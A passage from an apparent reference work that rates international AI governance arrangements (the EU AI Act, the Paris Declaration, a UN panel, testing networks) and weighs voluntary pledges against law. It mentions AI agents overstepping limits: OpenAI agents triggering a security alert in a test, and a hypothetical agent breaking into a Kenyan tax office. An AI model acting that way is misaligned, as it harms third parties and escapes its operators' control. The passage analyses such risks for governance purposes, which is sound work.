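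Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Amazon were not on the Paris lists, but staff from all three helped develop the Dumfries principles, which required less of the companies than Paris would have.

### The ratings

No outside body has rated these arrangements against the seven criteria, so the ratings below are this reference's own. "Met" means that an arrangement would satisfy the criterion if everyone it applies to followed it. "Partly" means that it would satisfy a useful part of the criterion. "Not" means that it contributes nothing, or contains only a request for someone else to act. The coverage ratings are based on which risks and systems a text deals with, even if its requirements are weak.

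| Arrangement | Coverage | Release rule | Stability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | Partly: all civilian AI, no military AI | Not: the panel may not prescribe | Partly: gives rivals shared evidence | Partly: open to every state, but the US opposed the panel's membership |
| Testing network | Partly: studies advanced models, sets no rules | Partly: improves the tests, decides nothing | Not: China was not a founding member | Partly: includes the US but not China |
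| Council of Europe treaty | Partly: harm to rights, with wide exemptions | Partly: requires risk assessment, sets no standard of safety | Not: leaves out defence | Partly: the US signed but is not bound; China did not sign |
| EU AI Act | Partly: misses military uses and most unreleased models | Partly: requires tests, but developers judge the results | Not: exempts military uses | Partly: binds foreign firms that sell in the EU |
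| Call for Control | Partly: frontier models, but does not specify misuse | Not: only asks companies to test | Not: contains no promise between rivals | Not: neither the US nor China signed at the launch |
| Paris Declaration | Met: grave misuse, loss of control and internal use | Partly: supports evaluation, but no result blocks release | Partly: early warning, without the US or China | Partly: some leading firms, few of the needed states |
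| Bridgetown summit | Partly: wide agenda, no military AI | Not: the framework is unwritten | Not: left out military AI | Partly: offers poor states help, but no state has agreed to rules |
| Dumfries House Principles | Partly: prudence at the frontier among many aims | Not: general values only | Not: no duties for states | Not: developed mainly with companies and experts |

| Arrangement | Verification | Response | Accountable adaptation |
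|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | Not: no right to inspect | Not: no emergency role | Partly: yearly reports, but no rules to update |
| Testing network | Partly: comparable tests, no right of access | Not: no power to act on a result | Partly: methods improve, with little outside accountability |
| Council of Europe treaty | Partly: states report on themselves | Partly: remedies for victims, negotiation between states | Partly: regular meetings, but every party must accept an amendment |
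| EU AI Act | Partly: strong powers over models on sale | Partly: fines and withdrawal, but incident reports can take days | Met: an adjustable threshold and review by courts |
| Call for Control | Not: only asks states to explore a body | Not: only asks for shared reports | Not: no review or decision-maker |
| Paris Declaration | Not: nobody checks the signatories | Partly: promises warnings, sets no penalty | Not: no review date, vote or appeal |
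| Bridgetown summit | Not: oversight is still a proposal | Not: no agreed procedure | Not: nobody has yet designed the process |
| Dumfries House Principles | Not: nobody checks | Not: no penalties or alerts | Not: no formal way to revise or appeal |

Only two of the 56 entries are "met", and nearly half are "not". But counting entries is a poor way to rank the arrangements, because the criteria do not matter equally in every case. For example, the UN panel was never meant to punish anyone, and a good yearly report could be more useful than a badly designed penalty.

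Some ratings are debatable. The EU's power to adapt its rules is rated "met" because the Commission can change the computing threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The Commission will need to use this power. If the number of operations needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, $10^{25}$ operations now achieve roughly what took ten times as many when the Act became law in 2024. A sceptic could lower the rating to "partly" because the Commission has not yet shown that it can update the threshold quickly enough.

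The Future of Life Institute's own comparison is organised around its seven building blocks and uses three grades: nonexistent, insufficient and sufficient. It finds no initiative on compliance mechanisms or emergency response. The ratings here are slightly higher on both, mainly because of the EU's powers to test and fine. The institute compiled its table when the UN panel was still "forthcoming", before those powers took effect and before the Paris promises on early warning.

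The two comparisons also measure different things. The institute assesses whether anyone has built a component, such as benefit sharing, while the seven criteria are for judging whether that component would change what states and companies do. The institute doesn't separately grade whether the rules calm a rivalry or whether the necessary states take part. Both comparisons find that none of the eight arrangements lets one government check what another is training.

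### The Paris Declaration in full

The Paris Declaration shows how much a rating can depend on a few words. It is a diplomatic statement that binds signatories politically but not legally. Its coverage is good. It addresses frontier models and names cyberattack, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covers models in training and in internal use, which the EU's law mostly misses. It does not define a frontier model, but a later technical standard could.

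The developers' firmest promise is to build mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. The promise excludes copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. The declaration acknowledges the risk that users will remove safeguards from such models but does not commit anyone to a particular remedy.

A shutdown mechanism also helps only if someone uses it. When OpenAI's agents first set off a security alert in June, the company was able to stop the test, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to. The Paris text doesn't specify what should trigger a shutdown or who should decide, so a company could fully keep its promise and still repeat that mistake.

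Developers' promise to support independent evaluation is looser, because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The first condition lets a developer decide that a model doesn't need an outside evaluation, and the second lets it keep whatever arrangement it already has. Neither condition specifies whether evaluators see the model before release, how long they get, whether they can test the version without safeguards, or who counts as qualified.

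Some flexibility is reasonable, since a small update to an old model should not need two months of outside testing, and a developer may have to protect its weights from a careless evaluator. But the declaration could have allowed for both by requiring developers to give a written reason whenever they declined an evaluation. As it stands, Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside assessors and may not have to change anything, which makes this shallow cooperation by the test that Downs and colleagues proposed.

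Signatories also promise "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This promise is weaker than it sounds because the duty depends on the country. A French developer must follow the EU's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and their government neither signed the declaration nor published its own testing framework. They must follow EU law for models they sell in the EU and state laws at home, but they already had to do so before they went to Paris.

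The declaration refers to oversight by national authorities and to credible outside evaluation, both of which would check models. Nobody has the job of checking whether the signatories keep their promises, and the declaration sets up no secretariat or yearly report. Published evaluation results and the promised channels for whistleblowers could still reveal a breach. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification in the list of urgent results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. The difference matters little so far, because no version describes how to verify anything.

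The declaration sets no penalty for a breach, such as loss of market access, money or membership. A journalist or customer could embarrass a company that broke its word, and in some countries a consumer regulator might treat a false public promise as deception. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that agreement to the principles should be a condition of access to markets. This would achieve little if a company could meet the condition just by signing. Requiring evidence of compliance would give the declaration real force, especially if the EU adopted the condition.

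The row has one "met", four "partly" and two "not". The score would rise most if the signatories named someone to check compliance and agreed what an evaluation must include. Both steps are possible without the United States or China. More signatures on the present text would not raise the score much.

### What they cover together

A regime made of several bodies can work if each fills the others' gaps, and this one might do so for a model on sale in Europe. Suppose an American developer releases a model there that is good at attacking water treatment plants. The testing network may already have a method for measuring that ability. The EU can require the developer to test the model, reduce the risk and report incidents, and can order the model withdrawn if the developer doesn't comply. The Paris signatories could warn others, and the UN panel could bring the evidence to governments that have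 no testing institute.

The arrangements do much worse if the developer never releases the model. In one hypothetical case, an American company's internal test goes wrong and an agent breaks into a tax office in Kenya. Kenya was a founding member of the testing network, and its president signed the Call for Control, but neither gives Kenya a right to be told. The EU's law doesn't help either, because the model is not on sale and the victim is outside the EU. If the company signed the Paris Declaration, it recognised the value of sharing timely information but did not promise to tell Kenya. Kenyan officials might learn about the break-in from their own logs, as Hugging Face did.

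Or suppose a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The Commission could order European sites to stop distributing it, but people could download it elsewhere. Nobody outside China would have had a right to test the model before its release. The gap here is due more to who has accepted the existing texts than to their wording.

None of the eight sets rules for military AI. The planned US-China incident channel would fill a small part of that gap if the two governments agree on when to use it. Other efforts outside the eight don't fill the remaining gaps. The American release framework gives only one government early access, and only to some models. WAICO and the San Francisco Declaration organise states but don't require safety tests. Singapore's framework convention is still a suggestion.

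Overlap makes the combined coverage smaller than it looks, because the same cautious companies tend to join everything. In an invented example with ten frontier developers, a pledge covers six, a law seven and a testing programme five. If these groups were unrelated, an average of 0.6 developers would be covered by none of the three (10 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5). But if all five developers in the testing programme also signed the pledge, and all six that signed the pledge are under the law, three developers are covered by none. A fourth arrangement that attracted the same companies would still leave those three uncovered.

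The combination therefore protects people fairly well against a commercial model from a developer that wants to sell in Europe. It offers much less protection against secret training, published weights, military use and emergencies in poor countries. The arrangements probably meet the lowest standard of adequacy, which is that the world is better off with them than without them. They fail the higher standard of keeping catastrophic risk below a ceiling, because nobody has set a ceiling or could tell whether the world was under it.

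### Do voluntary promises lead to binding ones?

Supporters of soft commitments accept much of this criticism but see the texts as a first step. Governments can sign a declaration in a day, then learn what works and turn the useful parts into law. In 1989, for example, two UN agencies started a voluntary procedure under which countries could refuse imports of dangerous pesticides and chemicals. In 1998 states turned it into a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, which took effect in 2004.

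AI governance has moved faster, with a pledge becoming a legal duty in less than two years. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. In its framework, each company was to identify the risks it would consider intolerable and explain how it would avoid them. In 2025 California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish such frameworks and follow them, and the EU's code of practice calls for something similar.

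The Seoul companies were less reliable on their own. They had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks, the part of their commitments that outsiders could check most easily. In March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then, and xAI's was only a draft.

Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. In Seoul the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping would not help if less careful developers continued. The argument has some force,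 as the race model shows, but the promise was useful mainly for the time when it became hard to keep.

A dispute over Google shows how hard it can be to establish a breach. The company made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be transparent. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and no one had the authority to decide who was right.

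The White House collected earlier promises from AI companies in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security without disclosing it, so the scores do not prove that they broke their promises. But customers and governments had no way to tell, which is a failure of the pledge even if the security was excellent.

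Critics also object that soft commitments can replace binding ones. A government that can point to a declaration feels less pressure to legislate, and a company can cite its signature as a reason not to regulate it. OpenAI came close to this in August 2025, when it asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with the US government. This could have spared companies duplicate work, but it could also have let a voluntary agreement replace a state law.

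The chemical industry offers a warning, because membership of its safety programme was a poor guide to performance. American manufacturers started the programme, called Responsible Care, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. It had no real penalties at first. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. The programme did not necessarily cause the difference, since companies with poor records may have joined to improve their image.

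Whether a pledge is worthwhile depends on how it affects when a law takes effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that a law would prevent 60 serious incidents a year and a pledge would prevent 15 a year until the law takes effect. Without the pledge, the law would take effect after four years.

| Case | Law arrives after | Incidents prevented in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 4 years | 360 |
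| Pledge speeds up the law | 3 years | 465 |
| Pledge delays the law | 8 years | 240 |

The pledge does more harm than good if it delays the law by more than 16 months. For a weaker pledge that prevented only 5 incidents a year, the limit would be about four and a half months.

The results of the Seoul and White House pledges suggest that pledges work best when outsiders can check them and a legislature is ready to make them law. A government that signs the Paris Declaration should therefore set a date for putting the promises into law and publish each developer's progress until then. The same should apply to the UN framework, particularly since Guterres leaves office at the end of December and cannot hold states to his deadline.

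### The G20 in Miami

The next chance to strengthen or weaken these arrangements is the summit of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. Leaders will meet on 14 and 15 December (Ceballos, 2026, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*), so as of 5 December there is no outcome to assess.

Washington's position has been public since September. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reports that the White House wanted members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The G20 can't compel anyone, but officials quote its statements when they defend decisions at home. If the leaders endorsed the American position, governments that dislike Guterres's framework could cite the endorsement as a reason to stay out of it. The leaders may also say little about AI. According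 to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, sources told the *South China Morning Post* in July that the United States had hollowed out the summit's agenda and saw it as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi.

A statement that only left room for new institutions would be a modest success for supporters of a regime. A definition of the "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi endorsed in Shenzhen would be a larger success, even if it came from their private meeting. If the Miami summit produces neither, supporters may have another chance in 2027, when Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Guterres wants states to finish the UN framework the same year.
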